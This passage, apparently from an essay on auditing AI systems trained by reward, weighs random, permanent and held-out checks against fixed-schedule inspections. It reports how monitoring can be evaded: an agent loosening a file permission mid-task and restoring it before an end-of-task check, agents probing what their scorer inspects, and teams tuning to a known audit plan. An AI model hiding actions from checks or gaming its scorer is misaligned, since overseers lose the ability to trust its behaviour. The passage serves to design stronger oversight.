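where r measures how much he dislikes risk. With λ at 1.2, β at 1 and k at 0, a very cautious worker (r = 4) puts 0.23 units into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. A less cautious worker (r = 1) puts in 0.31 and 0.12. If r is below about 0.4, he does only the easier task, just as he would if the employer announced equal pay for both. In that case secrecy only adds risk, for which the employer has to compensate him.

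Training on average reward does not make a policy risk-averse, because scoring 0 or 2 with equal chance reinforces its behavior about as much as always scoring 1. Developers could imitate risk aversion by rewarding the square root of the score on the randomly drawn dimension. Scores of 4 and 0 on two dimensions would then earn 1 on average, while scores of 2 and 2 would earn about 1.4. But scoring every dimension and rewarding the square root of each score would encourage the same balance, so the benefit would come from the square root rather than from concealing which dimension is inspected.

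An agent that reasons about its scorer might behave more cautiously when it doesn't know what the scorer checks. It might also try to find out, as the ExploitGym agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

Surprise inspections can help even when the inspected party doesn't mind risk. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose income depends on its reputation for quality, which the public updates after each inspection. If the firm knows the dates, it has little reason to make an effort just after an inspection and a strong reason just before the next. To motivate constant effort at the lowest cost, the regulator should make an inspection equally likely at every moment. If the regulator mainly wants information, regular dates are better, because quality has had little time to change just after an inspection. When both purposes matter,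 the regulator should inspect no firms for a period, then inspect some at a fixed time and the others at random times.

Random timing is not always best, even for creating incentives. A bank that takes reckless risks may collapse before a distant inspection date, so that date does little to deter it. The bank needs to face some risk of inspection at every moment. Someone who neglects a research project delays the success that would end it, so they will probably still be there when the inspector arrives. Inspections on regular dates can then deter neglect at lower cost than random ones.

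These arguments rely on people looking ahead. A policy that has learned only from past rewards can't prepare for an audit at a later training step. Within a task, however, it can learn to behave as if it were looking ahead, because the same inspection schedule repeats over thousands of attempts. Random timing within a task therefore has a clear advantage over a check at the end. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions, loosening a file permission at action 10 and restoring it at action 45. If the judge always inspects the system at the end, the agent is never penalized. A single inspection after a random action would find the permission loosened 70 percent of the time.

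Keeping the audit plan secret may matter most when it is kept from the people who train the policy. A development team that knows the plan can tune the rubric or choose a checkpoint to suit it, much as schools concentrated on the standards that state tests emphasized. The team also meets the conditions in Ederer and colleagues' model better than the policy does, since it probably knows more than the auditors about where shortcuts are easy to take and may be anxious to avoid a failed audit that would delay a release. Outside auditors could draw the dimensions to inspect from the pool after the team has submitted its checkpoint. The team would then have reason to prepare for every dimension in the pool, but still no reason to consider dimensions outside it.

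### Combining permanent, random and held-out checks

Auditors can use different approaches for different dimensions. They could always check for the most severe harms, draw other checks at random from a growing pool, and measure a few dimensions without using the results. Nobody has tested this combination as a whole.

For a coding agent, the permanent checks might cover whether it sends data to outside servers or destroys files the user needs. Even a small chance of missing these actions is a serious risk, and a program can check for many of them on every attempt. Yang and colleagues mention the option of never dropping certain criteria but don't test it.

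The random checks would cover less severe flaws that auditors have found by comparing checkpoints or attacking the rubric. Judges and programs would have to perform most of these checks, while people verified a sample of the verdicts and searched for new dimensions. The number of checks has to grow with the pool. Suppose a judge makes four random checks per attempt from a pool of 20 dimensions, checking each one 20 percent of the time. If a flaw gains 1 when uncaught and being caught lowers that result by 6, auditors need to check for it at least 17 percent of the time. Four checks are therefore enough for a pool of up to 24 dimensions. At 40, the rate would fall to 10 percent, and the flaw would again produce a net gain. Auditors could then add checks or draw the flaws with the largest net gains more often. Removing a dimension from the pool would risk the kind of decline that followed the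 end of payments to British doctors.

Measuring the held-out dimensions would indicate what happens to behavior that no one checks. Auditors could select these dimensions at random from newly found ones, excluding severe harms, and measure them at regular checkpoints. The schedule can be regular because the aim is to gather information rather than to deter. Once a result leads developers to change the training, that dimension should move into the pool and a new one should replace it.

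A few held-out dimensions provide little reassurance. If five chosen at random all hold steady, up to 45 percent of similar dimensions could still have gotten worse, at 95 percent confidence. The held-out dimensions may also differ from those nobody has thought of, since someone had to notice them.

Drawing criteria at random adds noise to training. Suppose a rubric has 20 equal criteria, and the better of two answers meets four that the other misses, while the other meets two that the better one misses. The full rubric always ranks them correctly. If the judge draws 10 criteria, the better answer scores higher 65 percent of the time and lower 11 percent of the time, and otherwise they tie. If it draws only four, the better answer scores higher 46 percent of the time and lower 18 percent. The policy still gets the right signal on average, but it needs more attempts to learn from it. Drawing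 fewer criteria saves money only when each check costs extra, as it does for human auditors, and not when one language model can grade the whole rubric in a single call, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

Changing the checks also makes audits harder to compare over time. If each audit covers five of 20 dimensions at random, two consecutive audits share only 1.25 dimensions on average. The total number of faults may rise because the policy has become worse or because the new checks are stricter. Auditors can report each dimension separately and use the permanent checks to compare audits. They can also store transcripts from earlier checkpoints and apply new checks to them, though this adds work.

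Random draws can also leave some dimensions unchecked for a long time. If each audit draws five of 20 dimensions, a given dimension has a 3 percent chance of being missed in 12 consecutive audits. Auditors can avoid this by shuffling the pool and working through all of it before reshuffling, which covers every dimension in four audits. Anyone who has kept track can then predict the last audit in each round, so auditors who want to surprise the development team should add a few repeat checks at random.

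Much of the remaining work falls on reviewers. Someone has to write instructions for every dimension in the pool, test whether reviewers apply them consistently, and update them as the agent gains new tools, even though each audit covers only a fraction of the dimensions. Reviewers who rarely apply a check may also become less reliable at it. They could catch more faults with a smaller pool that they know well than with a larger one that they apply badly.
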